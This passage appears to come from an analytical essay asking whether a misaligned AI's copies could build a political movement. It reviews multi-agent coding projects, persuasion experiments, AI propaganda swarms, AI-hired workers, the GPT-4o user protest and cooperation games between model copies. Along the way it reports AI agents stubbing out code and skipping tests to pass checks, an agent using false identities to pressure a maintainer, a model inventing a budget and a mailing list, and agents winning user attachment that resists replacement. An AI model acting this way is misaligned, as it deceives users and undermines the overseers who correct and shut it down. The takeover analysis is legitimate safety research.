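Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured duplicated effort in a simulation that used simple scripted agents instead of language models. When 32 agents chose freely from a pool of tasks, 78 percent of the tasks they completed repeated a teammate's finished work. Locks like Carlini's claim files reduced this only to 64 percent, because a lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time but does not stop one from redoing it later. When the agents could also consult a record of finished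 tasks, the repetition disappeared, and they completed more than three times as many distinct tasks per round as agents with no coordination. Sarkar was testing his own software, and real agents would give different figures, but the simulation helps explain why Carlini's copies needed the shared code and notes as well as the claim files.

The timing of coordination also matters. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports scripted tests in which 2 to 32 agents rewrote the same file at once, and each agent after the first added one conflict. Warning agents about collisions made no difference because the warnings always came after the edits. A planner that scheduled the edits beforehand prevented every conflict.

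Git doesn't detect some conflicts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives the example of two agents that have no information about each other. One writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Git merges the two edits without reporting a conflict, but the resulting code doesn't work.

### Translating Bun

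*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of its crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

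Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. One copy translated each file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth made the corrections. He used separate copies as reviewers because he thought a copy would be inclined to defend code it had written, as human programmers are. The reviewers had the same weights as the writers and differed only in their instructions and context.

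About two minutes into the full run, the copies began undoing each other's work. They were sharing one folder, and one of them ran a git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, including the other copies'. Another command brought the changes back, and a third threw unfinished work away. Giving each copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and divided the copies among four folders, 16 to each.

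The finished translation did not run at first. Fixing a problem with the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors, which the Rust compiler listed by file, so the copies could divide them up. Some copies, instructed to get the code to compile, replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Some also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

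Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could use them unchanged. The new version passed them all after 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, at a cost of around $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, though nobody has tested that. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool that it was already using the new version.

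Even so, Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust deletes that kind of line from the released version of a program, so a necessary step inside the line was deleted too. Neither the tests nor the reviewing copies had caught this fault.

The Bun team read about 113 tokens for every token it wrote. More than 90 percent of that input was text the computers had already processed and could reuse with little extra computation. The earlier estimate of ten to one was therefore low for teams like this.

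### What the people did

Sumner wrote little of the new code himself, but he made the important decisions, including to translate everything at once and to keep the old design. For most of the 11 days he read what the copies produced, and when he found a fault he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before accepting the result, he checked that the tests were running and that no copy had arranged to skip them.

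Carlini left his copies alone for longer, but he spent most of his effort on the environment they worked in. He found good test suites, watched for repeated mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He made one copy responsible for removing duplicated code, another for documentation and a third for criticising the design. When the copies kept breaking things that had worked, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. According to Willison's summary, the compiler specialist Chris Lattner, who reviewed the result, concluded that AI now automates writing code and that design and stewardship matter more.

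Both men could also give the copies a reliable standard to work towards, because GCC and the old version of Bun already did what the new programs were supposed to do. The agents in July also had coordinators, but no such standard to correct their false belief about the scorer.

A human faction with such a workforce would need far fewer skilled people. One engineer did what he thought would otherwise have taken three people a year, so a leader might need one supervisor where he once needed a department. But the leader would depend heavily on that supervisor and would have trouble replacing him. A misaligned AI without human allies would need copies to do the supervising as well. Anthropic, the host, also consented to both projects.

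### When a team beats a single agent

Neither project had a comparison group, so they can't show how much the number of copies contributed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled study. They gave tasks from six benchmarks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked either as a single agent or as one of four kinds of team:

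- agents that worked separately, with a program joining their answers together unchecked
- agents under a coordinator that assigned the work and checked it
- agents that debated with one another
- agents with a coordinator that could also talk among themselves

This gave 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Teams and single agents had the same tools and about the same total computation, so the experiment tests whether it is better to divide that computation among several agents or give it all to one. The last two columns of the table show how far the success rates of the best and worst kinds of team differed from the single agent's.

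| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average the teams did almost exactly as well as the single agents. They did best in financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read the regulatory news and a third looked at the company's operations. A coordinator then combined their findings.

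In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and made the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked supplies that every agent could already see. The messages between them used up computation needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator held this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how much more often teams failed. Across all six benchmarks, single agents failed at about 53 percent of their tasks, teams whose agents worked separately at 63 percent and teams with a coordinator at 54 percent. A coordinator thus removed most of the harm from splitting up the work, but on average it did not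 make the team better than one agent.

Kim and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The statistical support for this threshold weakens once they allow for having only six benchmarks. Their teams had at most nine agents, and their models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best.

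Larger teams are also harder to direct. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a coordinator that kept four agents from interfering with each other but, when it had eight, assigned several to different parts of the same file. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports on teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose, while total token use rose throughout. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications, so it does not show that eight is the best team size.

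### Newer models gain less from a team

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, repeated the comparison with much stronger models and longer tasks. An agent had to build a whole program or library without seeing the tests used to score it. It either worked alone or was allowed to hand parts of the job to up to 20 copies of itself. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they let the team use more resources than the single agent.

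On randomly chosen tasks, the team's test pass rate was only about 1 to 5 percentage points higher than the single agent's, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the team's advantage is hard to see in any one case.

The team helped more on hard tasks, mainly because single agents stopped checking their work too soon. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points from having a team. But it gained 6.7 points working alone when it was also told to try out the original program thoroughly before starting. That instruction made little difference with two later models, and the team's advantage shrank to 6.0 and then 2.8 points as single agents improved.

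In much longer runs, a team clearly beat a single agent on one of three hard tasks, even at equal cost. On that task, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file, while the team divided its code into parts that were easier to work on. Dividing the work caused trouble in an extra case, where a main agent wrote the core of a program and gave nine other agents a library each. The result failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, and 69 of those needed a connection between the libraries and the core that no agent had been assigned to build.

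If the trend continues, the number of copies will matter less for any one project, because a single copy will do the work nearly as well for much less money. Large numbers would still matter to a movement with thousands of separate jobs to do. The 300 million copies Karnofsky imagined would be much more useful to an organisation with a branch in every town than to one trying to write a single good plan.

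### Which of a movement's jobs copies could do

Lyu and colleagues say that teams of agents have done well where results are easy to check and the parts need little integration. The studies above did not test political work, so any comparison with a movement's jobs involves some guesswork.

Accounts fit this description best. A party with 500 branches could give each branch's books to a different copy to check against the bank statements. The statements matter because a second copy with the same weights might misread an entry in the same way as the first. The closest evidence is the financial analysis in the study by Kim and colleagues, where teams gained most, although analysing a company is different from keeping a branch's books.

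Research is also easy to divide, for example by giving each copy one opponent's voting record. Checking a claim against its source is much easier than noticing what a search has missed. The modest gains in web research, and the large loss when nobody checked the agents' answers, suggest that a movement would need a good editor more than many researchers.

Copies could easily have written the leaflets that B-v's few intellectuals struggled to produce in their spare time. One copy could adapt a leaflet for each town, and another could check the facts. But leaflets, like code, can conflict even when each looks fine by itself. One might promise farmers higher grain prices while another promises city workers cheaper bread. No test like Bun's can show whether a leaflet will win anyone over, and somebody still has to deliver it.

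Logistics is harder to divide. One speaker's journey can be planned separately, but if 300 speakers share 20 vans, every change affects the other journeys. A computer can check the timetable for double bookings before anyone sets out, so a single copy could probably do this work well, where a team of copies would disrupt each other's plans.

Copies help much less with one-time decisions that nobody can test beforehand. In 1931 Hitler had to decide whether the SA should obey Brüning's decree, and he had no reference to check his answer against. A leader who must judge whether a new recruit is a police spy may not find out for months, and by then the arrests may have begun. He could ask 1,000 copies for advice, but if they all had the same weights and information, he would learn little more from their agreement than from the first answer.

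## Persuading and mobilising people: what copies can reach

A copy that writes a leaflet cannot predict whether it will persuade anyone. Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to an AI system. In these experiments, recent models have been more persuasive than skilled humans. It is much less clear that they can get people to turn up, take risks or stay with a cause.

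### One conversation at a time

The most thorough test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

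The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The tournament winners in the table below were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed at persuading strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. All effects are differences from the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

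| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems also converted more opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

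Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. After two four-hour sessions they did slightly better, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. At full speed it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when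 more of its claims were false.

The AI's advantage over the best humans seems to come mostly from volume. It would still be very valuable to a movement, because even a slowed-down copy argued as well as a coached elite debater, and no party has ever had thousands of such debaters to send out.

### What the persuasion was worth

The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

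Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants. Among those who answered the policy questions again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

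A changed opinion is also a poor guide to what someone will do. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested AI persuasion on real petitions and donations with 14,779 people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no sign that what changed people's attitudes also changed their behaviour. A copy that is very good at winning arguments may therefore be no better than other copies at getting people to act.

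A copy that held one 14-minute persuasive conversation after another could have about 100 a day, so 1,000 copies could have 4.5 million in 45 days. Hitler needed six years of public appearances to reach a total attendance that large. But the people at his rallies had come to hear him, while Hackenburg's participants were paid about £12 an hour. Paying listeners at that rate for 4.5 million conversations would cost about £12.6 million. If the effect faded as it did in the study, the average listener would be about two points more favourable ten months later. The copies could talk to the same people again, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

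The experiments did not test most of what a movement asks of people. Nobody had to join anything, come back the following week or give up more than a pound. Every participant had agreed to take part in a study, and people who would ignore a stranger's message may react differently. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and such people spread Nazi membership through the clubs of German towns.

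### Invented crowds

Copies can also reach people who never agreed to a conversation, by posing as a crowd of people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) explain how this might work in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. An operator gives each agent a persona with its own name and memory. The agents find out which communities use a platform and what each believes. They then post the same idea in several of these communities, in each community's style, and they like one another's posts.

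A reader who meets an idea in several places, from people who seem unconnected, may conclude that most people hold it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, so the reader may adopt the idea and pass it on. The trick depends on the reader mistaking the posts for independent opinions, since 1,000 posts written by one model on one instruction provide no more evidence than a single post.

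Some of this has already happened. Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Russian network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. But Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they attribute to swarms "conditional claims". They project that one operator could run thousands of personas, which could test millions of variations on a message and push people into antidemocratic action. They also expect some people to respond by trusting unverified posts less.

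Researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere simulated such a campaign on a small imitation of Twitter with 50 AI agents (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*). Ten agents were operators who had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign and half against it.

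The operators worked under three conditions. In the first they knew only the goal. In the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they met regularly to discuss results and adopt a common strategy. Orlando and colleagues ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
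| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Once the operators knew their teammates, they supported one another almost as much as when they planned together. This fits what happened at OpenAI in July, where agents that found each other needed little formal organisation. Planning together brought more re-shares from ordinary users, but not more comments or a more varied audience.

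The ordinary users were also AI agents, so the simulation shows language models influencing language models. The setting was also very favourable to the campaign, because one account in five belonged to it. On a platform with 100 million users, the same share would mean 20 million false accounts. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. He quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that such campaigns are "already technically possible". Luceri is surely right that agents can run one, but the simulation doesn't show whether people would believe it.

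The table also shows that the operators' posts were far more alike than the ordinary users' posts, which had a similarity of only about 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable when ten accounts promote one candidate. But platforms look for coordinated campaigns by searching for accounts that behave too much alike, so the similarity that helps copies work together may also expose them. However, Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to become good enough at varying their style and timing to escape such detectors.

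### A campaign that reached very few people

Warnings about future influence campaigns are much more common than measurements of what real ones achieved. Schroeder and colleagues give figures for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran false Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign may not have failed completely by its own standards.

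People ran this campaign before language models could write convincing posts. Schroeder and colleagues see it as an example of the limits that AI could remove, since human staff are expensive, work slowly and can test only a few messages. AI may remove those limits on writing, but the agency's main difficulty seems to have been that most users saw little of its work. Better posts solve this only if people or the platform's algorithm spread them.

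Campaigns can also post through accounts that already have an audience. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post messages that an AI system has written for them. The organiser sends out one instruction, the system turns it into thousands of messages, each in the style of the person who will post it, and the supporters only have to approve the text. The paper cites press reports that a platform called LogiVote sells such a service and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. These sales show that campaigns want the service, but not that it changes votes.

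This arrangement avoids the weakness of invented crowds, because friends and neighbours already know the person whose name is on the post. The movement still needs supporters, though. They do less work than B-v's overstretched intellectuals did, but each can close the app, refuse a message or show it to a journalist.

An agent can also use false identities to put pressure on a single person. In the UK AI Security Institute's case from August 2026, an AI agent did this to a software maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into a shared piece of software, so the agent was targeting someone for the position they held, much as Lenin wanted helpers in the customs service. The agent still needed the real maintainer to agree, and the maintainer refused. We can't tell from one refusal how often such pressure would succeed, especially against someone who was tired or working alone.

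### Twenty-three people in a park

Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025 for an event that AI agents had organised. The agents belonged to AI Village, a project in which models from several companies work together in public, so they were not copies of one model. They had set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people.

AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how badly some of this went. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, made up a budget and sent one email in 26 days. Another agent negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. By the twentieth day, the people running the project had told the agents to give up on a venue and pick a park, and o3 chose one. It then referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist, and the agents spent four days looking for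 it even though several humans told them it wasn't there. The agents did write the story, make the slides and a sign-up form, and advertise the event on Twitter.

People did everything that had to happen in the park. The project's staff supplied someone to stream the event. Larissa Schiavo, who had answered an agent's request on Twitter, brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes on how it should continue. When the agents tried to thank her with a pizza, they could not order one without a credit card. (A running club nearby happened to have three left over.)

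The 23 were a fairly unusual audience. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that most of them were people she knew, including one of her bosses, her fiancé and others interested in AI safety, although one person had flown in from Texas. She worked with a group that studies whether AI systems might be conscious. She helped mainly out of curiosity, and partly because she thought it would be good to have an example of a human treating a harmless request from an AI in good faith. She also admits she was flattered to learn that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". None of this required her to believe in the agents' cause, and their story about a dystopian city may not count as one.

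A year later newer models tried again with much more help. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) records that four agents received a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time. She rented them a proper venue. More than 70 people signed up, which took a few seconds, but only 15 came on the Saturday evening. AI Digest warns that its summary, written by an AI system, may contain mistakes. The two events were too different for a fair comparison, but the second suggests that better models and more money don't automatically bring a bigger crowd.

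Another agent, Claude Fable 5, had joined during the week and found several faults in the plans. On the day of the event, Anthropic suspended all access to that model because of a US government export order. The remaining agents carried on because they ran on other models. If all the agents had been copies of Fable 5, the order would have removed them all at once, leaving only Schiavo and her friends to run the evening.

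Of the people in these cases, Schiavo comes closest to being a cadre. She helped the agents twice, brought in other people and knew how to run an event. But the second time, AI Digest had assigned her to the agents and given her the right to push back on their plans. Her help shows that agents can work through a capable human when their host arranges it. A challenger would have to find someone like her without the host's help, and keep her working with it once its requests could cause harm.

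### Hired hands

AI agents that can't find volunteers can offer money. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them search for people by skill, place and price, and pay them for work that must be done in person. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* gives making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as examples. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the company's count.

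The site had far more workers than work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February, which had attracted more than 50,000 applications. Only 37 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded as filling a place. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. These figures come from the site's first weeks, and the site may have improved since.

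The number of employers that were AI agents is also uncertain. Of the 303 jobs, 99 came through channels meant for software, but a person could have used these too, and the count would miss any agent operating a web browser. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, including those that had used the software channels, so workers could not tell whether a person or an AI agent had hired them.

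The median pay was $25 per worker. At that price a challenger could hire 1,000 people for one small task for $25,000, though a dangerous task would presumably cost more. Some jobs already had an obvious political use. One kind paid about a dollar for a social media action, such as following an account, and a single advertisement could offer 500 places. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that platforms find this kind of support harder to detect than a network of bots, because it comes from real people with real accounts.

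These workers are hired hands, and they can hardly be loyal to an employer whose identity they don't know. Their ignorance has some advantages for a challenger, since they can't betray a plan they have never seen. But an undercover police officer could apply for the same job, and an AI agent could not easily tell the officer from a genuine applicant. Hired labour also needs a steady supply of money, which the authorities can freeze, and a marketplace, which can ban the customer. The SA was in a much better position because its men largely paid their own way.

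### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Better evidence of loyalty comes from people whom nobody paid or recruited. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users protested, often under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they described the old model as a companion or substitute therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, but in early 2026 it announced that it would end API access to the model that February.

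Attachment was only one of the motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest and finds signs of a personal bond in 402 (27 percent). Other users complained that the change had disrupted work they had built around GPT-4o. Many, especially paying customers, objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

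The protest included some organised action. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme and puts 6,262 of them, or 11 percent, under collective action, which includes circulating petitions and keeping the issue in public view. Nearly three times as many dealt with users' experience of the model or their trust in OpenAI. These are counts of posts, so a few very active people may have written a large share of them.

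Unlike the hired workers, these users cared about a particular AI system and took its side against its host, with some success, at least for a while. If a model could produce such attachment on purpose, it might gain defenders when its developer wanted to switch it off. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers the attachment a safety problem for that reason.

But these studies give no evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign or asked for it. The users wanted the model to keep talking to them, and people can want that very much without being willing to follow its orders. A leader's followers accept at least some orders. The protesters were closer to Lenin's sympathisers, and most of them only needed to write a post.

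Unlike the trained loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, the users' attachment to GPT-4o also did not pass to the next model, and it made many of them hostile to GPT-5. An AI system that relied on such people would have trouble replacing itself with a more capable model. It could still run as many copies of the old model as it liked, because users who missed GPT-4o wanted that model back and had no reason to care which copy answered them.

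### Votes, signatures and bodies in the street

Copies cannot vote, so a movement that wants to win elections has to persuade people who can. The conversation experiments measured small donations, petition signing and opinions about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the effect might be different for something as important as choosing a candidate. Someone who moves a few points towards a party's position on one issue may still vote for its opponent out of habit, or stay at home.

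Movements also need legally recognised people to stand for office, open bank accounts and sign leases. In 2025 one of AI Village's agents could not finish setting up an invitation because the website required phone verification, and in 2026 Schiavo had to sign for the venue. Better models may get past many such checks, and a forged or borrowed identity may be enough for a while. But the person named on the papers can withdraw consent, and a court can order them to hand over the money.

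People in the street are harder still to replace. The SA's marches and brawls made the Nazis look like a force that the state had to reckon with. A challenger could hire a crowd, but it would probably leave as soon as the police told it to. A crowd that stays shows that its members are willing to be hurt or go to prison, which makes a government more hesitant to use force. Copies can't show this willingness, because nobody can beat or imprison them. The most a host can do is switch them off, and if they run on his own machines, he can do it without anyone outside noticing.

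None of the people in these cases took a serious risk for an AI system. The volunteers in San Francisco gave up some evenings, GPT-4o's defenders signed petitions, and the donors in the experiment gave away part of a pound they had just received. Men kept joining the SA while its members were dying in street fights. An experimenter could not ethically ask anyone to take such risks, so the first good evidence on whether people would take them for an AI system may come from a real attempt.

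## Experiments on whether copies of one model stay alike

If few people will take serious risks for an AI system, a challenger has to rely more on the copies, which are useful to it only while they keep working towards the same goal. The OpenAI agents did so for several days in July 2026, but that episode was not a designed experiment, so it is hard to tell why they did. Researchers have tested parts of the question with games and simulated jobs. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the exact numbers matter less than how copies came to agree or differ.

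### Telling a model that it faces itself

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, some theorists expect cooperation because each copy can assume that the other will choose as it does. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. If there are two players and the pool holds *T* points, a player who put in *C* of them earns:

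(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T* ÷ 2

Suppose one player contributes 8 points and the other 2. The pool of 10 grows to 16 and each player gets 8 back, so the first ends the round with 10 points and the second with 16. Each contributed point returns only 0.8 to the giver, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But the players earn 16 each if both contribute everything, compared with 10 each if neither contributes.

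Long and Teplica instructed each model to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own points, or simply to follow the rules. They told it that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. In the first two studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself, averaged over 100 games.

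| | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the belief made selfish models more generous and cooperative models less so. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were imagining an opponent as clever as themselves, which might make a cooperative player wary of betrayal. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the effects shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect, since Sonnet 4's output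 in one game included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder about the game rules".

Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, for 50 games in each condition. When Long and Teplica told the instances they were copies, cooperative copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round than when they weren't told, the opposite of the first study's result. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish copies of Llama 4 stopped contributing sooner. GPT-4o showed no significant change, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

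So the belief can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the model, its instructions and even the wording. Sharing weights did not guarantee cooperation. Four copies of Llama 4 with neutral instructions contributed almost nothing by the end of the game, even when told they were copies. The points were worth nothing outside the game and the players could not talk to each other, so copies with a real common project might cooperate more.

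### How a group of copies agrees on a letter

Copies that start without an agreed way of doing things can still develop one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, studied this with the naming game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. A typical game worked like this:

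1. A program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters, in a shuffled order, and chooses one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, including what its partners chose.
5. The program picks another pair and repeats the procedure.

Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a group or rewarded them for group-wide agreement. Yet every model's groups settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

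The groups also preferred some letters to others, even when a single agent did not. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M. In its first game, an agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After that game, an agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched to its partner's letter if it hadn't, so choices in the second game were also about evenly split.

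A preference for M appeared in the third game, among agents that had failed to match twice. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. Agents with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Across all the common histories, M's share rose to 56 percent. Other agents then encountered M more often, matched with it more often and kept it, until everyone used it. In groups of Llama 3 agents, all 40 runs ended with everyone using M.

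This is a problem for Shulman's idea that an owner could test a few copies for loyalty before making millions more. A fresh copy of Llama 3.1 would show no preference between Q and M in any test, but a group of copies would still develop one. An owner would have to test whole groups for long enough that the copies could influence each other.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always played the other. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority had to make up about 25 percent of a group to change its convention. With these models, the share needed ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2, a majority. Letters that groups tended to favour were harder to displace. The two extremes aren't strictly comparable, because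 the Llama 3 groups were twice as large and their agents remembered three games instead of five. Still, a host who wanted to sway a group of copies by planting a few agents could not assume that the human figure applied. Agents also lose nothing by giving up a letter, and a goal instilled by training might be much harder to displace.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, object that the models recognised a well-known game and reproduced conventions from their training data. Ashery and colleagues had tried to prevent this by replacing the letters with random six-character strings, chosen so that a single agent had almost no preference between them. The groups still favoured one string. Ashery and colleagues add in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength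 and direction of the bias vary between models.

The reply is fairly convincing about the bias, since a player can know the game without knowing which of two random strings to choose. The objection is stronger against the claim that the agents invented the habit of converging. Whether they invented it or learned it hardly matters to a challenger, though, because copies of one model have all learned from the same data, and a shared memory of how such games go would itself help them coordinate.

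### Losing sight of a goal

The naming game lasted only a short time for each agent, but a movement's work can go on for months. "Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fund's shares in a simulated market. The standing instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over several quarters, the agents received news reports and emails that pressed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering them to change.

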